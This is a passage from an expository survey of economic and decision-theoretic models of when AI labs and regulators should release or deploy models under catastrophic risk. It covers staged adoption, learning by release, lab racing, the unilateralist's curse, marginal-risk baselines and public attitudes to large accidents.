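Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the output gained by switching today. On the right, pλη is the rate at which a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The brackets contain the loss to a trapped sector, which is all the old technology's future output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Because the probability and the loss are multiplied, a planner needs to know both to decide.

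In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and p starts at 20%. Half the sectors would be trapped, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula gives these shares of sectors using it:

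| Year | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology begins about nine years earlier than adoption of the slower-growing one, because its advantage over the old technology builds up sooner. After about year 22 its adoption falls behind, partly because damage grows with the technology's quality, so a trapped sector loses more. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their total value.

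Both reasons depend on damage being larger than the technology's output. If damage is smaller, faster growth should speed up adoption. If the planner doesn't know how large the damage would be, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if expected damage is small.

In their working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) call the best adoption path "gradual and convex", meaning that adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. "Convex" here does not describe how harm grows with severity. Adoption accelerates because expected damage is proportional to the probability of disaster, p, so as p falls, the planner can accept sectors with much larger potential damage. If sectors differ in how well the technology suits them rather than in potential damage, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

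In this model, the shape of harm matters through how total damage rises with the share of sectors using the technology. The planner starts with the sectors that would suffer least, so total damage grows faster than that share. In the numerical example, if the share is X, total damage is (X + 2X²) times the technology's quality. Gradual adoption is best because the planner can leave the most dangerous uses until last. If every sector were identical, they should all adopt the technology on the same day. A lab could copy the gradual approach only if it can control what people use its AI model for.

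Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they count only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax at the same rate in every sector can delay adoption but can't change the order, whereas banning use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date can change it.

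### Learning by release

Some harms may show only when people use a model. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about their working paper, lists this first among the reasons to go faster. Gans (2025) makes it the central assumption of *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He concludes that if people can learn about harms only from real use, it is generally better to adopt AI sooner, especially if the decision is reversible.

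In a draft paper, Gans (2024) models a planner who chooses x, the share of full scale at which to release a technology in the first of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability that the harm shows in that period is also x. A full release is therefore certain to show whether the technology is harmful, and the planner learns nothing if x is zero. Gans calls the alternative, in which evidence arrives without any use of the technology, "lab learning".

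The earlier weights example fits this model if the benefit is 1 per period at full scale, a harmful model does harm of 10 per period, and both periods count equally. If the lab can withdraw the model without loss, for instance because it hosts it, its expected payoff is:

x(1 − 10p) + max{0, (1 − px) − 10p(1 − x)}

The first term is the payoff in the first period. The second is the payoff in the second period, when the lab releases the model to everyone unless harm has appeared or releasing it would be worse than not releasing it. When p is 8%, full release is worth 0.20 + 0.92 = 1.12. Holding the model back is worth only 0.20, because the lab learns nothing by waiting.

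The assumption about learning makes more difference when p is higher. At 15%, full release has an expected loss of 0.50 in the first period, but it is followed by an 85% chance of a benefit of 1, so it is worth 0.35 overall. If tests could reveal the truth without a release, the lab would wait and expect 0.85. If only release can reveal it, waiting is worth nothing. More generally, with benefit b, harm d and a weight of β on the second period, the lab should release the model if:

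p < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

With these numbers, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18%, compared with 10% for a lab that must decide now or never. The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the threshold 2/9, but Gans's objective function implies a plus sign.

If the lab can't withdraw the model, it has to keep whatever scale it chose in the first period, even if the model proves harmful. With p at 8%, the payoff becomes:

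0.20 + 0.92x − 0.72x²

The term is squared because a larger release increases both the chance that the lab discovers harm and the amount of harm it cannot undo. The best first release, about 64% of full scale, is worth 0.49, compared with 0.40 for full release and 0.20 for waiting. As p rises, the best first release shrinks until it reaches 41% at a p of about 11.8%. At any higher p, the lab should release nothing. Between 11.8% and 14.3%, the limit given by the draft's formula, even the best partial release has a negative expected payoff.

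The table compares the rules for the first period, assuming that tests before release, where they are possible, reveal the truth.

| | Learning before release | Learning by release |
|---|---|---|
| Lab can withdraw the model | Release to everyone if p is below 10%, otherwise wait | Release to everyone if p is below 18%, otherwise release nothing |
| Lab can't withdraw the model | Release to everyone if p is below 5.3%, otherwise wait | Release to everyone if p is below 5.3%, in part if it is below 11.8%, otherwise release nothing |

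Learning by release doesn't always favour moving faster. When the lab can't withdraw the model and p is 8%, the lab would release to everyone if it expected to learn nothing, but to only 64% at first if it expected to learn. When p is 11%, the prospect of learning raises the first release from zero to about 45%. Gans says this prospect makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder.

These results assume that damage is proportional to scale. The best choice changes if damage instead grows with the square of scale and full release is as harmful as before. When the lab can't withdraw the model and p is 8%, the best first release is about 60% of full scale and is worth 0.80. If damage grows with the square root of scale, full release is best and is worth 0.40, while a 10% release is worth 0.09, which is less than waiting is worth. Learning from a small release is much more attractive when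 damage is convex in scale, because the lab gets information while most of the damage is still avoidable.

The best size for a first release also depends on how fast information grows with scale. With proportional damage, if the probability that a release of scale x reveals the harm is √x instead of x, the best first release falls from 64% to 46%. If the probability is x², because the harm appears only when use is widespread, the best first release rises to 78%. A lab that wants to learn from a release therefore needs to know how both damage and information grow with scale.

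Gans also finds that preparing to repair harm can partly replace learning by release, because discovering damage early is less valuable when better defences make it smaller. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends more small experiments with AI and looking for ways to make adoption more reversible. In the 8% example, the ability to withdraw the model raises the value of the best decision from 0.49 to 1.12.

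### Testing on some users

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies the choice between releasing a model to everybody and first testing it on a limited group of users. The developer can withdraw the model after the first period. The variable φ measures how far the model's behaviour departs, in either direction, from what people want, and its average is zero. The harm each user causes is proportional to φ², so expected harm is proportional to the variance of φ, which the paper calls uncertainty.

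Harm here is convex in φ, which directly affects the release decision. If harm were proportional to φ, departures in opposite directions would cancel out and expected harm would be zero. Because harm grows with the square of φ, uncertainty about φ is enough to make a model too dangerous to release. Harm is still proportional to the number of users, so the scale-damage curve is linear.

If m people take part in a test, the probability of learning something useful is (m/κ)ᵃ, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees it and a is less than 1. The first few testers therefore reveal the most. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule is to release the model to everyone at once if its benefit is at least as large as its expected harm. Otherwise, for a population of N, the best test size is:

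m = κ(aΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − a)), or κ if that is smaller

If both periods count equally, Λ is a ratio of two per-person amounts. The numerator is the expected net benefit of being able to release the model after good news and withdraw it after bad news. The denominator is the expected net harm of letting one more person use it during the test.

For example, suppose that the benefit is 1, a harmful model does harm of 10, and p is 15%. The expected net harm of using the model now is 0.5, and the expected benefit after a successful test is 0.85, so Λ is 1.7. Let a be one half. If testing on 1% of the population is enough to guarantee an answer, the lab should test on that 1%. If only full release guarantees an answer, it should test on 72%. Raising p to 50% would reduce that 72% to 0.4%, but would not change the 1%.

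In this model, it is always worth running at least a small test, because the first testers provide a lot of information with very little harm. This result assumes that testing has no fixed costs. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with fixed costs, it would be best neither to test nor to release some AI models. The result also assumes that a small test does little damage, which is unlikely if one tester could steal the weights or publish a method for making a weapon.

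Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why a tax on harm may not be enough to make a developer test. Suppose a regulator thinks p is 15%, the developer thinks it is 5%, and the developer must pay for any harm that occurs. The developer expects to pay 0.5 per user for a benefit of 1, so it releases the model to everyone, even though the regulator expects harm of 1.5 per user. A tax set in advance could correct for the difference in beliefs if the regulator knew what the developer believed, but the developer could lower the tax by pretending to be more pessimistic.

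They propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the first period, then approve or withdraw the model based on the results. This leads to the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. It also works when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, because it doesn't rely on payment afterwards. But if the regulator's beliefs are wrong, the policy will reflect those mistakes.

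The model's treatment of irreversible release is its weakest part for a lab that might publish model weights. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator allows any release with a positive expected benefit and forbids the rest. In the running example, the threshold is 10%. But an irreversible release still has consequences in the second period, and a lab that waits can still release later. Once the model includes both, the threshold for full release is 5.3%.

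*Pilot Early, Commit Late* examines a similar choice for firms that buy AI, which can deploy it, run a pilot or wait. In this model, firms learn how to use AI, not whether it harms anyone. A pilot is better than waiting if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Faster progress can delay full deployment, because a system installed today may capture only part of later improvements. For example, if a firm is 80% likely to want the later technology and today's system would capture only 30% of the improvement, better prospects for that technology strengthen the case for waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can justify delay, but because of harm rather than obsolescence.

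### Growth and the risk of extinction

In the models so far, twice the benefit is twice as good. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what happens if additional wealth matters less as people get richer. In his main model, each year that people use AI to speed up growth raises consumption per person by g = 10% but carries a probability ε that everyone dies. People choose how many years to use AI this way, and if they survive, their consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

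Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from consumption c, with death counted as zero. People should continue until:

v(c) = g/ε, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones sets v at 6 today. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. How quickly v rises depends on relative risk aversion, γ. Welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption if γ is 1, and has an upper limit if γ is above 1.

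With a 1% risk of extinction per year, Jones's results are:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Changing γ from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 25. Extinction is a single outcome of fixed size, so the harm is the same in every row and only the value of the benefits changes. A lab and its critics could agree on the probability and severity of the worst outcome and still disagree about release because they assume different values of γ.

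The probability matters just as much. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/ε is 5, below today's v of 6, so people should stop at once for all three values of γ. Whether to start depends only on whether ε is below g/6, or about 1.7% a year. Below that, γ determines how long to continue. Jones says he made up the figures of 1% and 2%, so the table is useful for comparing assumptions, not for setting an acceptable risk.

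Even unlimited growth doesn't justify much risk if welfare has an upper limit. Under Jones's assumptions, welfare today is 6 and its limit is 7 when γ is 2. A technology that gave everyone infinite consumption would then justify a one-time extinction risk of at most about 14%. When γ is 3, the limit is 6.5 and the largest acceptable risk is about 8%.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. With γ at 2, v is 2.5 for someone with half the average American's consumption and 13 for someone with twice as much. At a risk of 1% a year, the first person would want to continue and the second would want to stop immediately. This is a problem for any lab that estimates a release's benefits from the preferences of its own well-paid staff.

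Jones identifies one large exception, which is when AI leads to medical advances that lengthen lives. The benefit, like the harm, is then measured in years of life, and its value falls more slowly than that of extra consumption. For instance, if success would double everyone's remaining years, people who wanted to maximise their expected years of life would accept any one-time risk of death below 50%.

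In Jones's model, people can't learn about the danger or reduce it by waiting. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), an essay for effective altruists, adds to it pauses that make AI safer. A correction in August 2025 fixed a programming error that had affected the original results on how long to pause. In the corrected results, some pauses are worthwhile.

### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the possibility of longer lives much further. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and Bostrom assumes that, if it goes well, it would reduce death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone, P, satisfies:

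(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

The threshold is about 97%, but it depends heavily on the assumed benefit. It would be 33% if success added only 20 years to people's lives. The original threshold would fall to 83% if each person's welfare grew with the square root of their remaining years, or to about 44% if people discounted future years of life by 3% a year. As in Jones's model, curvature and discounting reduce the value of the benefits without changing the harm.

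Even if launching now is better than never launching, waiting may be better still if safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom weighs this against the people who would die of other causes in the meantime. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which P falls. His assumptions imply that people should wait until:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀)

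If P starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, developers should launch at once, because waiting lowers P too little. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait about nine years, and if it falls by 50% a year, about four. The best delay is therefore longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. In many cases, Bostrom favors moving quickly until developers have a superintelligent system, then pausing briefly before deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

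Bostrom counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations will see extinction as a much larger loss, and Bostrom notes that he has argued before that very long delays could then be justified if they reduce the risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

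Launching can also raise average life expectancy when it will probably kill everyone. If P is 96%, launching raises the average from 40 years to 56, but everyone dies at once in 96 cases out of 100. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's results follow from his assumptions, but a lab can't treat 97% as an acceptable level of risk without also accepting his estimate of the benefits, his exclusion of future people and, in the simplest version, his treatment of every year of life as equally valuable.

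### Which assumptions fit which harms

Education is an example in both of the main models. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools start using language models, they may be unable to stop, even if students learn less. Gans argues that a lab can't find out before release how students will respond. They may lose motivation because AI makes assessment harder, but benefit later from personalised teaching. If both are right, a lab has to release the model to learn its effects, and the release is hard to reverse. The results above then favour starting with some schools when p is moderate.

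Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, so tests of the model alone reveal little about them. By contrast, Gans thinks learning in the lab works for products that behave there much as they do in use, such as many drugs and building materials.

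Learning by release is poorly suited to the risk that AI will help someone make biological weapons. In Gans's model, withdrawing a harmful AI ends the harm. If a harmful AI in the running example also caused damage of 100 that lasted after the lab withdrew it, the threshold for full release would fall from 2/11 to 2/111, or about 1.8%. A small release may not help either, because one user could be enough to start an epidemic. But experts can test for dangerous abilities before release, so the closest match is the model in which the lab learns before release and cannot undo a release.

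The model's weakness is that it assumes time or testing will reveal the danger. If failures are too rare for any feasible number of tests to rule out, the lab has to decide based on its current estimates of their probability and severity.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that p falls with time, whatever the level of use. This assumption also fits a lab whose model resembles others already in public use, because the lab can learn about its own model from their record without releasing anything. A lab with a much more capable model can learn less from that record, since the new abilities may be what makes its model dangerous.

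Learning by release works better for harms from overload. If a model floods software maintainers with security reports, the backlog should become visible within weeks, and a lab that hosts the model can then limit its use. A small first release should also do little harm, because damage from overload is probably convex in scale.

The assumption that damage grows with a technology's quality also fits some harms better than others. It is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, because a more capable model is a better tool for people who misuse it. But a better model should make fewer mistakes, so the assumption is less plausible for harms like bad medical advice or faulty code, and faster progress is a weaker reason to delay when those are the concern.

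One general-purpose model could cause all of these kinds of harm, so a lab may need to learn in both ways. It can test whether the model helps with weapons before release, then host it for a growing share of users to learn whether it harms schools or overloads maintainers.

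## How competition between labs changes the decision

The decision models so far assume a single decision-maker, who can keep a dangerous AI model out of use by waiting. A lab with rivals can't count on this, because if it holds a model back, another lab may release a similar one and create much the same danger. A rule that works well for a single decision-maker can therefore work badly when several labs follow it.

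### A race in which everyone bears the ruin

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. If it is safe, the player who didn't deploy it gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

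Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following if:

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

This formula doesn't include D, so a larger loss doesn't slow the race. Neither does a more convex harm function, since it only changes D. The probability of safety still matters, but only because an unsafe AGI brings no prize.

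Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows how valuable a safe AGI must be to meet three standards.

| Standard | If ruin costs each player 50 | If ruin costs each player 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The leader expects a net gain | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| The two players together expect a net gain | 12.2 | 112.2 |

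Tan calls the range between the thresholds in the first two rows the "suicide region", where a player deploys despite expecting a net loss. For example, if V is 5 and D is 50, the leader expects to lose 1.5 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each would rather lead. Both would be better off if neither deployed, because each would then lose nothing. More severe ruin widens the region because it raises the second threshold without changing the first.

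Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so attacking becomes less attractive the more destructive a war would be. In the AGI race, waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys anyway. For the same reason, Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Liability and a shared prize

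Waiting regains value if the leader has something to lose that the follower doesn't. If the follower gets nothing and the leader must pay K when its AGI proves unsafe, leading is better only if:

V > [I + (1 − π)K]/π

In the example with D at 50, a liability of 20 raises the threshold from 1.1 to 3.3. A liability of 100, or 2D, raises it to 12.2, the level at which the two players together expect a net gain. Nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers post it in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AGI without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 10 would be enough in the example, because the developer would lose it even if the uncertified AGI turned out to be safe, whereas it would pay the liability of 100 only if the AGI were unsafe.

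Sharing the prize also makes waiting more attractive. The follower's share must be at least:

S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

This is about 45% when D is 50 and 49.5% when D is 500. A share of 20% would raise the threshold only from 1.1 to 1.9. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to redistribute the profits from AGI.

These calculations count only the two players' losses. If each player would lose 50 but the world as a whole would lose 1,000, deployment would be worthwhile for society only if V were at least 112, and the liability would have to be 1,000 instead of 100.

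### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would give its owner economic and military dominance. This assumption is too strong for ordinary releases, since several labs already sell similar models. But relaxing it alone doesn't make the size of the harm, D, matter, because D cancels out regardless of the follower's share.

The assumption that ruin is equally likely whoever leads is more important. If a lab's AGI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, and the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading is:

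π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

Suppose π₁ is 90%. If the rival's AGI is 95% likely to be safe, the lab should lead only if V is above 3.9 when D is 50, or 28.9 when D is 500, so a higher D now gives the lab more reason to hold back. If the rival's AGI is only 80% likely to be safe and D is 50, leading is better even if a safe AGI is worth nothing, because it prevents a more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Two labs may each believe that they are the safer one, and they will then race harder if they think ruin would be worse.

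The model also depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, drop this assumption. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a probability x of being first. If the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating is worthwhile only if:

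(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the left side is 20. With a shared loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. With a shared loss of 30, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. But if one country has already accelerated, the other will suffer the loss anyway, so it should accelerate too, however large the loss is.

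*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives a formula for when a mutual pause is stable. If winning is worth W and ruin is a loss of D, neither side gains by breaking the pause once the probability of ruin is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W. Convex harm could therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, but each side still needs assurance that the other is keeping it.

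Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how much assurance firms need before they stop racing. In their model, two firms develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop permanently, and the other sees it immediately. Both firms stop by the time the danger is high enough that each would stop if the other did. With values from the paper's examples, doubling the danger at every level of technology moves that time from about 3.5 to 1.7 units. But if firms are slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster happens, and they certainly will if they also trust each other too little.

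When the firms in this model stop, they do so only to protect their own profits. A higher probability of disaster makes them stop sooner, but greater harm to everyone else does not change their decisions, even if the disaster would kill millions of people.

Better safety research may not end the race between labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that are in danger when AI gets ahead of safety research. Faster safety progress makes them more willing to slow down, but both may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can advance.

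Some experimental evidence also suggests that competition can matter more than risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk to the person who chose it. The maximum risk was set at 10%, 60% or 90%, and the data did not support an effect of this maximum on people's choices. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. This is surprising because each person bore the risk of their own choices, so the risk did not cancel out as it does in Tan's model. However, people playing a simple game may behave differently from managers running a lab.

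### The unilateralist's curse

Labs could release too many dangerous models even if none of them cared about winning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each person estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

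Suppose several labs could each publish the weights of similar models, and publishing would have a true value of −1. No lab is selfish or biased, but each lab's estimate of that value has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication is worthwhile. If the labs decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes follows from the earlier formula for at least one leak. It is about 50% for four labs, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

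The formula assumes that the labs' errors are independent. If a flawed test led them all to make the same error, ten labs would be no more likely to publish than one. The formula also fits published weights better than hosted models, because a single publication makes the weights available to everyone.

Convex harm can make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose the true harm is four times the benefit. If harm is proportional to severity, a lab has to underestimate severity by a factor of more than four to release the model by mistake. If harm grows with the square of severity, a factor of more than two is enough.

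Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for example by requiring a higher estimate before acting. They calculate that if the true values of possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four people should each act only if their estimate is above about 1. In the example, this threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken publication from 50% to 9%. If the true value were +1 instead, there would still be a 94% chance that at least one of the four published. A majority vote also works well, reducing the chance of a mistake among five labs from 58% to about 3%, though competition law may limit what rivals can agree on.

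One objection is that people who defied the majority have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that defiance may have helped in the past because people were too deferential. Labs competing to release models probably aren't too deferential. But the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If every lab had to consent before any could release a useful defensive tool, the most pessimistic lab would decide whether it was released.

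### Counting only the harm a release adds

A lab may argue that it should count only the harm its release adds to what would happen anyway. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on a new model may inconvenience its users without protecting anyone. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) finds versions of this reasoning in the safety frameworks of at least six companies. The paper accepts that measuring added risk is sensible in general, but calls for more scrutiny of using a competitor's model as the baseline.

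A lab may not know how capable or well protected its rival's model is. Weakening the lab's own safeguards also leaves total misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. With accidents, a second model more clearly adds harm. If it gives the same dangerous medical advice as the first, more people are exposed to that advice and more are harmed.

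*Marginal Risk is BS*, another online essay, replies that every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by ten points, although each can call its own contribution small. A lab can also make any increase look small by splitting it into several releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests that the problem is the choice of baseline. If the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, each release raises it for the next. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the accumulated increase.

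A comment on the essay shows how much harm this reasoning can leave uncounted. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whichever is first has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so each of the three can say that it adds only 2.88 points. Those three additions sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk.

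The shape of the scale-damage curve partly determines whether labs reach a good result by counting the harm each release adds. Suppose ten labs can each release a model with a benefit of 6, and total damage is 100 if they all do. If damage grows with the square of the number of releases, the third release adds 5 and the fourth adds 7. Labs that release only when the benefit exceeds the added harm will stop at three releases, which is the best number for society.

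If damage grows with the square root of the number of releases, the first release adds about 32 in damage and the tenth about 5. If each release also brings a benefit of 6, no lab would release first, but once seven have released, each of the other three adds less than 6 in damage and should go ahead. When all ten have released, no lab can improve matters by withdrawing alone, even though the total damage of 100 exceeds the total benefit of 60. Each lab is right to consider only the damage it adds if the others' choices are fixed, but labs that all reason this way can remain in a situation that they should leave together.

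A lab's choices may also affect what its rivals do. If a lab weakens its safeguards and two rivals weaken theirs in response, it should count the resulting harm as part of what it adds. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could set the standard for the whole industry this way. They also note that arguing the harm would have happened anyway may fail in court. For example, a worker might develop cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when the exposure from any two would have been enough to cause it. Some courts would hold all five mines liable, even though no single mine could have prevented the illness.

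### What is best for the lab and for society

The ten labs in the example counted all the harm they added, whoever suffered it. Suppose instead that each lab considers only its own interests, and that it keeps the whole benefit of 6 but bears only a tenth of the harm it adds. In the convex case, the tenth release adds 19 in harm, but the lab bears only 1.9 of it, which is less than its benefit, so all ten labs release. Society loses 40, when it could have gained 9 from three releases.

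If each lab had to pay for all the damage it added, the number of releases would fall back to three. In the concave case, the same payment would keep a lab from releasing first, but it would not be enough to make any lab withdraw once all ten had released. For the labs to withdraw, they would need an agreement or a government rule that applied to all of them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the distinction between private and social harm to the speed of research. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs complete the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on the share of resources they devote to research. Adding more labs makes each one race harder. Safety audits that don't limit speed, such as those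 in the White House accord of September 2026, don't slow the race in this model because each lab still gains as much from going faster. If every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace.

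## How people and safety regulators weigh large losses

If a government sets one rule for all labs, it has to decide how much a large disaster should count compared with many small ones. It could ask the public or copy the limits that regulators already apply to hazards such as chemical plants, but the two approaches would lead to different rules. In most surveys, people give no extra weight to deaths that happen together, while the Dutch limit for hazardous plants weights such deaths much more heavily.

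### Surveys about large accidents

Someone who is catastrophe averse thinks one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and someone who is catastrophe accepting has the opposite preference. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed surveys in which people made choices like this on behalf of society, and they found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed.

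The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the best-known of these studies in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Some participants read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The expected number of deaths is 400 either way, but 78% chose the gamble. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of lives saved, and 72% chose to save 200 people for certain. Druckman (2001) found that 68% chose the certain option when the descriptions mentioned only lives saved, 23% when they mentioned only deaths, and 43% when they mentioned both.

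Fischhoff (1983) assumed that people naturally think about such choices in terms of deaths. He varied the number of deaths from 100 to 100,000, along with the probabilities, and in every version at least 70% of participants chose the gamble. Slovic and colleagues (1984) asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25–30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

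Rheinberger (2010) estimated a harm function from people's choices about road safety. If harm is proportional to xᵞ, where x is the number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person has a γ above 1. His estimate was 0.84, which makes an accident with six deaths about 4.5 times as bad as an accident with one. On the same curve, 1,000 deaths would be only 331 times as bad as one, but the choices in his study involved at most six deaths a year.

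The three results that favour catastrophe aversion differ greatly. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) asked about nuclear accidents that would kill thousands, and found that participants cared more about the number of deaths than about the probability of an accident. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because, unlike road accidents, they are rare and outside anyone's personal control. Many AI disasters would also be rare and outside the victims' control, so the nuclear study may be a better guide to attitudes about AI than the road-safety studies. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French officials, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the constraints of their jobs.

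Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. Both options cause one death on average, but the second has a 26% chance of causing at least two deaths. Of 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the question, 42 out of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

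The question remains open in more recent work. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, found that students judging risks to other people's health were risk-averse when the outcomes were losses. The students also disliked giving people unequal chances, which may explain some of the results that look like catastrophe acceptance.

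### Fairness and catastrophe avoidance

Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. If everyone got the same dose, each would have a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners got serum, in double doses, their risk would be 5% and the southerners' would be 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths would be ten. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which is the more catastrophic option under Rheinberger and Treich's definition.

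This is weak evidence that people accept catastrophes, because the two options have almost the same spread in the number of deaths, with a standard deviation of 3.00 for equal doses and 2.96 for unequal ones. Participants were almost certainly responding to the unfairness of giving southerners nothing. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers nearly matched people's choices.

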